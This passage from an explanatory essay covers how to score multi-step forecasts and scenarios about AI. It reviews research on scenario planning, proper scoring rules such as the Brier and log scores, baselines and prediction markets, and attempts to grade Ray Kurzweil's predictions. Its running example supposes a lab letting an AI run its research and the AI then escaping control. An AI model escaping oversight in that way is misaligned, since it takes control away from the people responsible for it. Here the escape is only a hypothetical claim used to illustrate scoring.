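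The report concludes that the case for probabilities is strongest when a scenario mainly projects one quantity and weakest when it tells a complex story. But it adds that probabilities become more valuable as the audience grows larger and more varied, because the writers can no longer explain to each reader how seriously to take each story. An AI scenario published online is a complex story with a large, varied audience, so it would be reasonable to expect its author to give probabilities for its main claims, if not for the whole plot.

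### Experiments on confidence

Paul Schoemaker, who studied Shell's use of scenarios, thought the conjunction fallacy might be useful. Managers tend to be too sure the future will look the way they expect. If detailed stories make unusual futures feel more likely, then several different stories might make managers less sure. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, described this as using one set of biases to counteract another.

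He asked MBA students to estimate things such as profit margins and market shares, with a range around each estimate. After working with scenarios, the students gave wider ranges, which suggests they had become less confident. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found the opposite. Their psychology undergraduates forecast quantities such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate five decades ahead, and those who had used one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group.

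Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results may differ because Schoemaker had no control group or because his students knew more about their subjects. The kind of thinking people do may also matter. According to a note in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning*, Schoemaker also found that people's ranges could become narrower when he asked them to give reasons for extreme outcomes, because they didn't believe their own reasons.

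Phadnis and colleagues then ran three field experiments with people who plan or use American freight transport, including company executives and government planners. Before seeing any scenario, each expert said whether a public agency should make certain investments, such as new roads or rail lines, and how sure they were. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios. The experts discussed their scenario in the morning of a workshop and answered the questions again. In the afternoon they heard about all the scenarios and answered a third time.

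At a state transport department, 55% of 343 judgements changed between the first and last rounds, but overall confidence did not change significantly. At a port, 69% of 285 judgements changed, while average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%. So the scenarios may have changed many judgements without changing overall confidence. But these experts rated their confidence in a recommendation, whereas Schoemaker's students estimated quantities. For example, someone can become much less sure what trade will look like in 30 years and remain certain that a port needs a better rail link.

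Experts' answers after working with only one scenario are more worrying. At the port, 47% of all changed judgements became more favourable to the investment, but the figure was 63% where the group had found the investment useful in its own scenario. The scenarios were assigned at random, so receiving one was no evidence that it would happen. Yet the experts' advice about the real decision tended to move towards whatever suited their scenario. They may have learned something relevant from it, and some agreement was inevitable because the same people had just voted on how useful each investment was. Even so, this suggests that someone who has read only one detailed AI story should be wary of how much it has changed their mind.

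The third experiment, at a federal agency, had a more encouraging result. Experts chose the least flexible way of investing 65% of the time before seeing several scenarios and 50% of the time afterward. Scenario planning is partly meant to encourage people to keep their options open. But none of the three experiments had a control group, and in none of them was it possible to check whether the investments turned out well.

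Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, report that they also failed to reproduce Schoemaker's result. They see this and the freight experiments as growing evidence that scenario planning doesn't work through the conjunction fallacy. The freight experiments are weak evidence for that because they measured a different kind of confidence. Derbyshire and colleagues also count 23 ways of creating scenarios, few of which anyone has tested, so a result for one may not hold for another.

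A later experiment tested how changing a single word in the usual method affects people's estimates. Derbyshire and colleagues showed 264 people with university degrees diagrams of what might affect COVID-19 deaths in England and British house prices. They asked each person for a high and a low value for a date some months ahead, requesting "plausible" values from some, "probable" values from others and "surprising" values from others. For house prices, the average gap between high and low was about £76,000 with "probable", £91,000 with "plausible" and £193,000 with "surprising". For deaths, the difference between "probable" and "plausible" was not statistically significant.

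Planners ask for plausible futures to get people to think beyond probable ones, but the word seems to have little of that effect. The experiment's results also suggest that people may interpret statements about plausibility as statements about probability, which would help explain why "equally sound" was such an unhelpful label for the emission scenarios. More complicated diagrams didn't significantly change the ranges, although a diagram is much less vivid than a story. A wider range is an improvement only if the narrower one would have missed the true value too often, and the experiment didn't measure that.

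### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

The Good Judgment Project, one of five university teams in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community, did measure accuracy. It randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Each course took about 45 minutes. In the first year, almost 1,600 people forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011.

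The scenario course taught people to consider more possible futures and to map them with decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1. For example, someone might read three convincing stories, each with a different candidate winning an election, and give each candidate a 40% chance, for an impossible total of 120%. Philip Tetlock, a member of the team, had found this error when he took experts through scenario exercises for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The probability course taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average different estimates and to watch for overconfidence.

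The project scored forecasts by their squared errors, so lower scores are better. The table averages the published first-year scores of people who worked alone, people who could see others' forecasts and people who worked in teams. It covers questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Forecasts made in | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
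| Middle two weeks | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Last week | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Both courses improved accuracy overall, and probability training improved it significantly more. In this table, almost all of the benefit of scenario training comes in the first week. This may be because imagining alternatives helps most when there is little news, but Mellers and colleagues didn't test this explanation. In the second year, they kept the probability course and dropped the scenario one.

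These results are better evidence for thinking about several futures than for writing stories. The volunteers did not write long narratives, and much of their course taught them to avoid the mistakes that narratives encourage. Their questions also stayed open for about three months on average, whereas an AI scenario may cover several years.

### Kokotajlo's defence of the full story

Daniel Kokotajlo is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI. He wrote a similar story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. For both, he made his best guess about the near future, then assumed it was right and made another guess about what would come next. Interviewed for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he agreed that a full story is "way less likely to be true" than a few specific claims. For example, if each of five yearly instalments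 had a 60% chance of being right given that the earlier ones were, the whole story would have about an 8% chance of being right.

He sees stories as a supplement to ordinary forecasting. Writing out every step can expose plot holes in a future that had seemed plausible, or show that each step toward a future that had seemed crazy makes sense. It also gives people something concrete to disagree about. Two people arguing over whether takeoff (AI's progress from roughly human ability to far beyond it) will be "fast" or "slow" may discover, once each has told a story, that they meant different things.

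Schoemaker's students didn't believe their own reasons for extreme outcomes, which provides some support for the idea that spelling out a future can make it less convincing. When writing a scenario makes the writer more convinced, the change is harder to trust, because a good causal story makes each step seem sensible whether or not it is likely. The writer may have discovered something or may have been persuaded by the story itself. Estimating the probability of each step separately would help to tell which happened.

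Writing a story also doesn't expose every gap in a forecast. Kokotajlo had imagined AI assistants playing video games with their users, and he could write that without working out whether companies would find it worth the expense. He later told Collier that he should have done more "napkin math" on that question.

Another of his arguments is that writing a story can raise good questions, even if almost everything in the story turns out to be wrong. While writing about 2026, he had to decide what chatbots would say about themselves and their place in the world. He says he thought to ask this only because he had written the story that far.

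### Turning stories into questions

That suggests using scenarios to choose the questions and forecasters to estimate the probabilities, as J. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020. Forecasts on sets of short-term questions would then indicate which scenario the world was moving towards.

In 2026, researchers from RAND, an American policy research institute, and Metaculus, a forecasting website, set out a more detailed version called integrated strategic forecasting. It has five steps:

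1. The organisers agree on the topic, the time frame and who will use the results.
2. They write scenarios, break each one down into the forces behind it and the signals that would show those forces at work, and turn the signals into questions with clear answers. They keep the questions whose answers would be most useful for a decision.
3. They arrange the questions on a map that links each one to its signal and its underlying force.
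4. As forecasts change and answers arrive, they revise the scenarios, especially when an answer contradicts an important assumption.
5. They brief the decision-makers, then repeat the process in time with the organisation's planning.

In the running example, the claim that a lab lets AI run its research is too vague to score. One force behind it is the automation of research, and a signal might be a lab letting an AI choose its own experiments. A forecaster could then ask, "Will a leading lab state publicly, before July 2027, that an AI system chose and ran its experiments for a month without human approval?" People can put a probability on that question and check the answer later, and they can learn from the story why the question matters.

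How much we learn from comparing scenarios with events depends largely on which signals we track. If every scenario includes rising spending on AI computing, a correct forecast about spending can't show which scenario is coming true. A useful signal is one that differs between scenarios. Such signals may be hard to find early on, because scenarios that end very differently can begin in much the same way.

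## How can each part of a forecast be scored separately?

Once someone has turned a story into claims with probabilities, a grader can score each claim and add up the results. Some formulas give a different total when the grader divides the same story differently, but the log score doesn't. Subtracting a baseline's log score from the forecast's leaves obvious claims worth almost nothing. The method needs stated probabilities, so a forecast written as ordinary prose takes extra work, which the next section covers.

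### Why counting hits rewards padding

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a number. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

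Hit-counting isn't strictly proper, because it ignores the probabilities. Someone who gave a claim 51% gets the same mark as someone who gave it 99%. Forecasters can, however, raise their expected hit rate by adding easy claims. In the running example, the forecaster gives B (a lab lets AI run its research) a probability of 60%, and C (the AI then escapes) 50% if B happens, or 30% overall. A story containing only B and C would have an expected hit rate of 45%, if C counts as a miss whenever B fails. Including the two easy claims raises that to 71%, and ten more like them would raise it to 90%, even though the forecaster would have learned nothing new about B or C.

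The simplest way to give more points for more confidence rewards forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a rule that sets the score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who correctly gives a die a 17% chance of landing on six averages 0.72 under this rule. Someone who says 5% averages 0.80, and saying 0% would score even higher.

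A rule like this is also unsuitable for grading old forecasts, even though forecasters can no longer change them, because it would rank the worse forecaster higher. *Scoring probabilistic forecasts* makes this case in meteorology, arguing that only proper scores evaluate forecasts consistently, whether or not anyone is trying to influence the forecaster.

### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score and the log score are two widely used strictly proper scoring rules. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

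For a yes-or-no claim, the Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the claim comes true and 0.36 if it fails. (The intelligence tournament in the previous section added up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles these numbers.) If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q, the expected score is

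p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right. The second is smallest when q equals p, so the forecaster does best by reporting the probability they believe.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores 0. Base-2 logarithms give the score in bits, the unit Yudkowsky suggested for improbability. A 60% forecast then scores −0.74 bits if the claim comes true and −1.32 bits if it doesn't.

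Here the expected score is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its slope is proportional to p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q equals p, so this rule is also strictly proper.

### Log scores add up along a chain

Taking logarithms turns the product in the rule for conjunctions into a sum:

log P(A and B) = log P(A) + log P(B|A)

The same holds if a step fails, except that the score uses the probability of failure instead of success. Suppose graders decide that the backlash against data centres happened but swayed no election. With the made-up numbers from the first section, the forecaster gave the backlash a probability of 0.8, and gave 0.7 to it swaying no election if it happened. The log scores are −0.322 and −0.515, which add up to −0.837. Scoring the whole outcome at once gives the same answer, because the forecaster gave it a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the logarithm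 of 0.56 is −0.837. If there had been no backlash, the score would have been log 0.2, or −2.32, and the second claim would not have been scored.

A longer chain works the same way, as long as each probability is conditional on everything earlier in the chain. This condition also stops a forecaster from getting credit twice for one insight. If a forecaster predicts that spending will rise by at least 20% and then that it will rise by at least 10%, the second claim has a probability of 1 given the first, so its log score is 0. Metaculus uses a rougher method in its tournaments, typically changing the weight of a question that is highly correlated with others.

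Few other scoring rules have a similar property. Smith and Bickel (2020), in *Additive Scoring Rules for Discrete Sample Spaces*, construct some that add up over a sequence of forecasts, but show that only the log score does so in the strongest sense. Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, derives the log score by requiring that scores add up, that they depend only on what was observed, and that the rule is strictly proper.

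### Subtracting a baseline

A log score on its own doesn't show whether a claim was hard. A forecaster who gives 97% to something everyone expects will score close to 0, the best possible result. The gain over baseline corrects for this:

gain = log₂(forecaster's probability for what happened) − log₂(baseline's probability for what happened)

Subtracting the baseline's score keeps a proper rule proper, as long as the baseline was fixed in advance. The amount subtracted depends on what happens but not on what the forecaster reports, so the same report still has the best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery make the general point, and Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, proves it for an app in which random guessing earns zero points. Dividing by the baseline's performance is riskier. Meteorologists often report a "skill score", which measures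 how much of the possible improvement over a reference forecast the forecaster achieved. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such ratios are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper.

If the baseline for a claim is 100%, nobody can gain anything from it. At a baseline of 95%, even a forecaster who was certain of the claim would gain only 0.07 bits. B has a baseline of 20%, so a forecaster could gain up to 2.32 bits from it. Copying the baseline always earns zero, so forecasters can't raise their total score by adding obvious claims and copying their baselines.

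### The running example, scored

This table shows what the forecaster gains or loses on each claim, in bits.

| Component | Baseline | Forecaster | Gain if true | Gain if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading lab releases a stronger model | 0.95 | 0.97 | +0.03 | −0.74 |
| Spending on AI computing rises | 0.95 | 0.97 | +0.03 | −0.74 |
| B: a lab lets AI run its research | 0.20 | 0.60 | +1.58 | −1.00 |
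| C: the AI then escapes, given B | 0.05 | 0.50 | +3.32 | −0.93 |

Suppose both easy claims come true. The story can then end in three ways. (The totals use unrounded figures.)

| Outcome | Hits among resolved claims | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| B fails, so nobody can test C | 2 of 3 | 0.03 + 0.03 − 1.00 = −0.94 |
| B comes true, C fails | 3 of 4 | 0.06 + 1.58 − 0.93 = +0.72 |
| B and C both come true | 4 of 4 | 0.06 + 1.58 + 3.32 = +4.97 |

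Counting hits gives the first two outcomes similar scores, 67% and 75%. But in the first, the forecaster was right only about what everyone expected and did worse than the informed outsider. The forecaster would need about 33 more easy claims like these, all of them coming true, to make up for the full bit lost on B. Even if each really had a 97% chance, all 33 would come true only 37% of the time, and each failure would subtract 0.74 bits from the score.

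In the second outcome, the forecaster did better than the outsider because of B, but the score for C is negative. Someone who reads only the total might trust this forecaster more about AI escaping, which would again be unearned credit, so a grader should also publish the score for each part.

The totals can also be read as ratios of probabilities. A gain of one bit means that the forecaster gave what happened twice the probability that the baseline did. The forecaster's probability was 0.52 times the outsider's in the first outcome and 1.65 times in the second. A reader who began evenly divided between the two sets of probabilities should now give the forecaster's set 34% in the first case and 62% in the second. This is why McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, thinks the log score fits so well with ordinary reasoning from evidence, since under it the more accurate forecast is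 always the one that the evidence favours.

A shift from 50% to 62% is small, and one story is a short track record. If the outsider's numbers are right, the forecaster should expect to lose about 0.64 bits on a story like this, but has roughly a one-in-five chance of finishing ahead.

The method scores sceptics the same way. A sceptic who gives B 5%, when the outsider gives it 20%, gains 0.25 bits if B fails and loses 2 bits if it comes true. A sceptic who also gives B 20% gains nothing if it fails, even if they wrote an article confidently predicting that nothing would happen.

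### Why the Brier score doesn't add up

The Brier scores for the separate parts of a forecast can be added to give a proper score, because the sum of proper scores for parts of a forecast is always proper, as Dawid and Musio (2014) point out in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*. But this total generally differs from the Brier score of the whole forecast, and the two can rank forecasters in opposite orders.

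In McCutcheon's example, one forecaster gives New York and Tokyo each a 1/2 chance of rain. Another gives New York 1/3 and Tokyo 4/5. Both forecasters treat rain in the two cities as independent, and it rains in both.

| | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/3 and 4/5 | Who does better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, city by city (lower is better) | 0.500 | 0.484 | Second |
| Brier, all four combinations at once (lower is better) | 0.750 | 0.844 | First |
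| Log score, either way (higher is better) | −2.00 | −1.91 | Second |

The city-by-city Brier total also depends on which questions the grader asks. If the grader asks first whether the two cities will have the same weather, and then whether it will rain in New York, the second forecaster's total drops from 0.484 to 0.471. A third forecaster, who gave New York 50% and Tokyo 52%, scores 0.480 with either set of questions. The third forecaster therefore beats the second on the city-by-city questions but loses on the new ones, even though the weather and both forecasters' beliefs are the same.

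Statisticians often split Brier scores to measure different aspects of forecasting skill. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes how to divide an average Brier score into terms that include calibration (whether events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time) and discrimination (whether events that happen got different probabilities from events that don't). These terms can help a forecaster improve, but they can't show which step of a multi-step forecast accounts for a good score.

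The Brier score works well for unrelated questions, but the log score is better for a chain of dependent claims because a grader can't change which forecaster wins by splitting the chain into different claims.

### Hanson's prediction markets

The economist Robin Hanson found a related advantage of the log score while designing prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as probabilities. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) proposed a market that anyone can join by changing the current probability. Traders are paid the score of their new probability minus the score of the one they replaced, so each payment is a gain over baseline, with the previous price as the baseline.

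A combinatorial market covers combinations of events as well as single ones, so traders can bet on rain on Tuesday given rain on Monday. Hanson proved that under the logarithmic rule, a bet on B given A leaves the market's probability of A unchanged. The trader wins or loses money only if A happens, but isn't betting on whether A happens. Hanson also proved that, with three or more possible outcomes, the logarithmic rule is the only one with this property.

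Suppose the market in the running example starts with the outsider's numbers, and a trader raises the probability of C given B from 5% to 50%. Under the logarithmic rule, the trader gains 3.32 bits if the AI escapes, loses 0.93 if a lab lets AI run its research but the AI doesn't escape, and gets nothing if B doesn't happen. These are the forecaster's scores for C in the table. The probability of B stays at 20%. Under the quadratic rule, which is equivalent to the Brier score, the same bet would raise the probability of B to about 22.5%.

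This matters when different people know about different steps. A security expert may have a good idea of whether an AI could escape but not know what labs will let it do. Under the logarithmic rule, that expert can correct the estimate for one step without changing the others. The result covers only automatic price changes, so if the news about C is also evidence about B, someone still has to place a separate bet on B.

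*Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, 2016) describes DAGGRE, a real market where traders could bet on combinations of claims. It ran from 2011 to 2013, with about 100 claims on foreign events at a time and some 300 users a month. Letting traders bet on all the combinations doesn't raise the sponsor's costs. The main obstacle is calculating the prices, which can become very slow because ten yes-or-no claims have 1,024 combinations and each extra claim doubles the number.

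### Who sets the baseline?

In the running example, the baseline can decide whether the forecaster appears to have done well. If the outsider had given B 40% instead of 20%, the forecaster would have gained only 0.58 bits when B came true, and the total after C failed would have been −0.28 instead of +0.72. Forecasters therefore have a reason to want low baselines for the claims that came true, and their critics to want high ones. Such disputes are hard to settle afterwards, as the argument over whether the data-centre forecast was obvious showed.

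Comparing two forecasters is safer when they forecast the same claims, because the grader subtracts the same baseline from both scores and it cancels out. If the claims differ, Gneiting and Raftery warn, a forecaster can seem better only because the questions were easier. A baseline reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. For a single forecaster, the best precaution is to have someone else write down the baseline in advance, and to also publish the results under a higher and a lower baseline.

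Metaculus offers two ready-made baselines. Its Baseline score compares every yes-or-no forecast with a 50% guess:

Baseline score = 100 × (log₂(probability given to what happened) + 1)

A 50% forecast scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. This baseline is neutral, but it gives full credit for obvious claims. In the running example, the forecaster would earn 96 points for each easy claim. If B then failed, the forecaster would lose 32 points but still finish with +159, which looks good. The informed outsider would have earned 253 on the same claims. The difference of −94 points corresponds to the −0.94 bits from before.

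Metaculus's Peer score is much closer to the gain over baseline. It is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and each other forecaster's log score on the question. If everyone gives a claim 97% and it comes true, everyone scores 0. If all the other forecasters had given the outsider's probabilities, the forecaster's Peer total after B failed would be −65, which is −0.94 bits converted to natural logarithms and multiplied by 100.

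Peer scores on any question add up to zero, so they measure how well a forecaster did relative to the crowd, not how accurate the crowd was. On an AI question, the crowd may consist mostly of people who already find such stories interesting, and they may give B a higher probability than an informed outsider would. Crowds also update their forecasts as news arrives, so a grader should judge a story published in January against the crowd's probabilities from January. By June, both the easy and the hard parts may be widely known.

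### Confident misses

The log score has no lower limit. A forecaster who gives something a probability of zero gets a score of minus infinity if it happens. Suppose the forecaster in the running example had given C 99% instead of 50%. This would have added one bit to the total if the AI escaped and subtracted 5.6 bits if it didn't. In the second case, the total would have been −4.92 instead of +0.72.

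The log score also penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence of the same size. In an example from Metaculus, an event has an 80% chance of happening. A forecaster who predicts 80% can expect a Baseline score (a form of log score) of 28, compared with 24 for predicting 70% and 21 for predicting 90%. The Brier score would penalize the two errors equally. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) examines this asymmetry in the log score.

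The economist Reinhard Selten objected that the log score makes it "an unforgivable sin" to call something impossible when it is merely very improbable. He also thought the score depended too much on differences between tiny probabilities, which people can rarely justify. McCutcheon replies that someone who gave an event no chance would accept any number of bets against it, and that the penalty is only about 40 bits even when an event given a one-in-a-trillion chance happens. He adds that differences between tiny probabilities hardly affect the average score, because such events almost never happen.

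That reply suits long records better than short ones. A forecaster with one published story has few scores to average, and a loss of 40 bits would outweigh everything else in the story. In practice, people limit the probabilities a forecaster can give. Metaculus accepts 0.1% to 99.9%, and Greenberg's app allows at most 99%, which makes the worst score on a true-or-false question about −57 points on a scale where the best is 10. The rule then remains proper only for people whose real beliefs lie within the limits. This is a serious drawback when the subject is a possible catastrophe, because with a floor of 1%, a forecaster has to give the same probability for a risk of one in 10,000 as for a risk of one in 100. A grader who sets a limit should announce it in advance and apply it to the baseline too.

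### Steps that nobody gets to test

If B fails, the forecaster gets no score for C. McCutcheon considers this an advantage of the log score. He imagines Amy and Beatrice forecasting a coin toss and a die roll that happens only if the coin lands tails. Both put the chance of heads at 70%, but Amy puts the chance of a six, if the die is rolled, at 1/3 and Beatrice puts it at 1/2. The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die. The Brier score, computed over the three possible outcomes, still ranks Beatrice above Amy.

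The same thing could happen with an AI story. Suppose two people both give B a 20% chance, but one gives C a 5% chance if B happens and the other gives it 50%. If B fails, their Brier scores over the whole story are 0.076 and 0.060. The person who expected an even chance of escape gets the better (lower) score, although no lab ever tested that belief. Their log scores are identical.

The drawback is that the boldest claim often goes unchecked. The outsider gives B a 20% chance, so there is an 80% chance that C will never be scored. Forecasters still do best by giving their true probability for C, because it will count if B happens, but the incentive is weak. If C's true probability is 5%, claiming 50% lowers the score by an average of 0.71 bits when B happens, but by only 0.14 bits once we include the 80% chance that it doesn't. If a wild claim depended on several unlikely steps, making it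 would barely lower the forecaster's average score. Forecasting sites have the same difficulty with conditional questions, which they cancel if the condition fails. If B doesn't happen, a grader should mark C "untested" instead of giving it a 0, which would look like a forecast that matched the baseline.

### The order of the chain

The story puts B before C, but a grader could first score whether an AI running a lab's research escaped. The forecaster gave that 30% and the outsider gave it 1%. The grader would then score whether a lab let AI run its research, given the answer to the first question. The table shows the gains if B comes true and C fails. It leaves out the easy claims, whose scores are the same in any order.

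| | B's share | C's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B first | +1.58 | −0.93 | +0.66 |
| C first | +1.16 | −0.50 | +0.66 |
| Average of the two | +1.37 | −0.71 | +0.66 |

Changing the order in which the parts are scored changes each part's share of the total, so the grader should fix the order before knowing the outcome. The total stays the same, because it depends only on the probability that each person gave to everything that happened.

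The last row shows the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It averages each claim's contribution over every possible order of the claims, so no single order has to be chosen. However, the number of orders grows from 24 for four claims to more than 3.6 million for ten. The forecaster must also supply enough probabilities to work out every combination of claims.

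Averaging also brings back the problem of untested steps. If B fails, scoring in the story's order gives B −1.00 and C nothing. Starting with C splits the loss evenly, because no such AI escaped and the outsider had thought that outcome more likely than the forecaster had. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives B −0.75 and C −0.25, even though nobody learned anything about how likely an AI is to escape once it runs a lab's research. When the steps in a story have a clear order, it is better to keep it. Averaging makes more sense for related claims with no natural sequence, such as rising spending and rising electricity use.

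## How should a forecast written as prose be split and weighted?

Most public forecasts about AI are written in ordinary prose, without probabilities. Before scoring one, a grader has to decide what it claims, how likely each claim looked at the time and how sure the author was. These decisions can affect the verdict as much as events do. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has published predictions about computers for decades, and graders have put his accuracy at 94%, 42%, 30% and 7%, though they didn't all grade the same list.

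### The crowd assessments of Ray Kurzweil

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contained predictions for 2009 and 2019. Kurzweil graded the 2009 predictions himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he judged 89 of 108 predictions from the book entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, for a total of 94%.

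In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". Each volunteer worked through the statements in a different random order. Armstrong allowed Kurzweil two extra years and told volunteers not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt. Nine people supplied 531 ratings. A separate group of volunteers, on the site Youtopia, chose which statements to rate.

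In the second part of *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong reported that 42% of the nine volunteers' ratings were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". The Youtopia figures were 30% and 57%. Nobody knows why the groups differed, but only the nine volunteers were told to judge each statement independently of the statements around it.

Armstrong ran another round in 2020, with 34 volunteers rating 105 statements about 2019. Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reviewed both rounds in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). In the 2020 round, 52% of ratings were strongly "false", and strong and weak false ratings together outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

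Neither round of scoring accounted for difficulty. The first set of instructions included the rule "No penalty for triviality", and *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told volunteers that a prediction that people will breathe oxygen counts as true. Armstrong had a good reason for this, since many predictions look trivial only in hindsight. But we can't use the percentages to judge how much Kurzweil knew until someone has assessed how difficult the predictions were. One volunteer warned that using the percentages to decide how far to trust him would misuse the data.

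### Where does one claim end?

Kurzweil counted 108 predictions where Armstrong counted 172 statements. A commenter on Armstrong's results pointed out that such a difference can inflate an author's score. Suppose a forecast contains five groups of four claims, and the last three claims in each group depend on the first. Three groups come true and two fail. An author who counts every successful claim separately but counts each failed group as one mistake gets 12 out of 14, or 86%. Counting either claims or groups consistently gives 60%.

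So a grader should split successes and failures by the same rule, and list the components before checking any of them. The natural rule is to split wherever one part could come true without the other. In a 1986 book about life in 2019, the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke predicted that the descendants of factory robots would work as undersea explorers, construction workers, crime fighters, nuclear plant inspectors, companions and astronauts. When the consultancy Arb Research graded this sentence in 2022, it scored at least five of the jobs separately, marking four right and the companions wrong. If Arb had graded the sentence as a whole, it would have been a miss. Splitting it shows which part failed, but also gives Clarke four hits for what was largely one idea, that robots would move into new kinds of work. To correct for this, the grader should make each baseline conditional on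 the claims already scored. For example, robots on building sites are less surprising once robots are inspecting reactors and exploring the sea bed.

The same remedy settles an argument about how to score a prediction containing the word "though". Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and added that local roads, though, would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, then objected that the second was only trivially true. Kurzweil had earned half the credit for a prediction whose only interesting part was false. Another commenter replied that "A, though B" asserts both A and B, so each deserves a mark. A third commenter thought B only clarified A and added almost no information.

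All three have a point, because the value of B depends on what happened to A. With no intelligent roads anywhere, local roads were almost certain to be conventional, so B's baseline was close to 100% and B could earn almost no credit. If intelligent roads had arrived, it would have been uncertain whether they had also spread to local streets, and a correct answer would have deserved credit.

Judging every statement on its own can also penalize an author twice for one mistake. Armstrong illustrated his rule with a forecast of a terrorist attack on a particular date, followed by a forecast that 4,006 people would die in it. If no attack takes place, both forecasts count as misses under this rule. It would be fairer to mark the death toll "untested".

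The commenter who analysed "though" read "A, because B" as claiming that B happens and that A happens if B does. This reading omits causation, since A and B can both happen for unrelated reasons. Kurzweil expected technology to make most meetings and most teaching remote by 2019. Remote meetings and teaching became common in 2020, but the cause was a pandemic, whose effects Armstrong told volunteers to ignore. A grader should score the outcome and the cause separately, and leave the cause unscored when nobody can establish it.

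Under these rules, this invented forecast about AI has four components: "Because spending on computing will keep rising, a leading lab will let AI run its research in 2027, though smaller labs will still depend on people."

| Component | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Spending on computing rises | On its own; baseline 0.95 |
| A leading lab lets AI run its research | On its own; baseline 0.20 |
| The extra spending helped cause this | Only if both happened and there is evidence about the cause |
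| Smaller labs still depend on people | Baseline 0.99 if no leading lab did it, 0.70 if one did |

The last claim can earn at most 0.01 bits if the bold claim fails and about 0.5 bits if it comes true.

Language models can do the splitting more cheaply, but not necessarily more consistently. Spicer (2025), in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, asked two models, both now well out of date, to list the technological predictions in one newspaper article by Isaac Asimov. GPT-4o found between 6 and 17, depending on the run, and o1 between 12 and 17. In a typical run, the model's list matched 10 of the 14 predictions Arb had found, and the model and Arb gave 7 of those 10 the same grade. Any percentage calculated from such lists depends partly on which run the grader kept.

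### Old news, repeats and vague claims

A claim that was already true when the author published it predicts only that nothing will change. Clarke's 1986 book, written as if from the future, described 1973 to 1993 as two decades without tangible progress in space exploration. Arb marked the claim right and rated its difficulty 4 out of 5, although 13 of those 20 years had already passed when the book came out. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 people would fully recognise that the brain has many specialised regions, but a commenter pointed out that anatomists had been describing such regions for centuries.

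Predicting that something will last isn't always easy, though. The volunteers rated Kurzweil's prediction that the human underclass would continue to be an issue as his most accurate for 2019. Armstrong defended the prediction, saying it was far from certain in 1999, when many people expected utopian changes.

Counting repeated claims separately exaggerates failures as well as successes. Another commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that a forecaster can turn the continuation of Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) into separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and so on, most of which will turn out true or false together. This kind of overlap worked against Kurzweil in the 2019 round, where all five statements that the volunteers unanimously called false were about virtual reality or lifelike projections of people. He was badly wrong about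 that technology, but counting five misses overstates how many different things he was wrong about.

Some claims are too vague to score. In the 2019 round, the volunteers disagreed most about the claim that computing was "everywhere", and so a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue". In the 2009 round, slightly more than 10% of the ratings were "cannot decide". Arb's graders were sometimes more generous. They marked a prediction that we should start worrying about "a higher level of values" for AI as right, while noting that it was "almost too vague to mean anything". It is better to leave such claims out and publish how many were omitted, so that readers can see how much of the forecast was testable.

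### Near misses and difficulty

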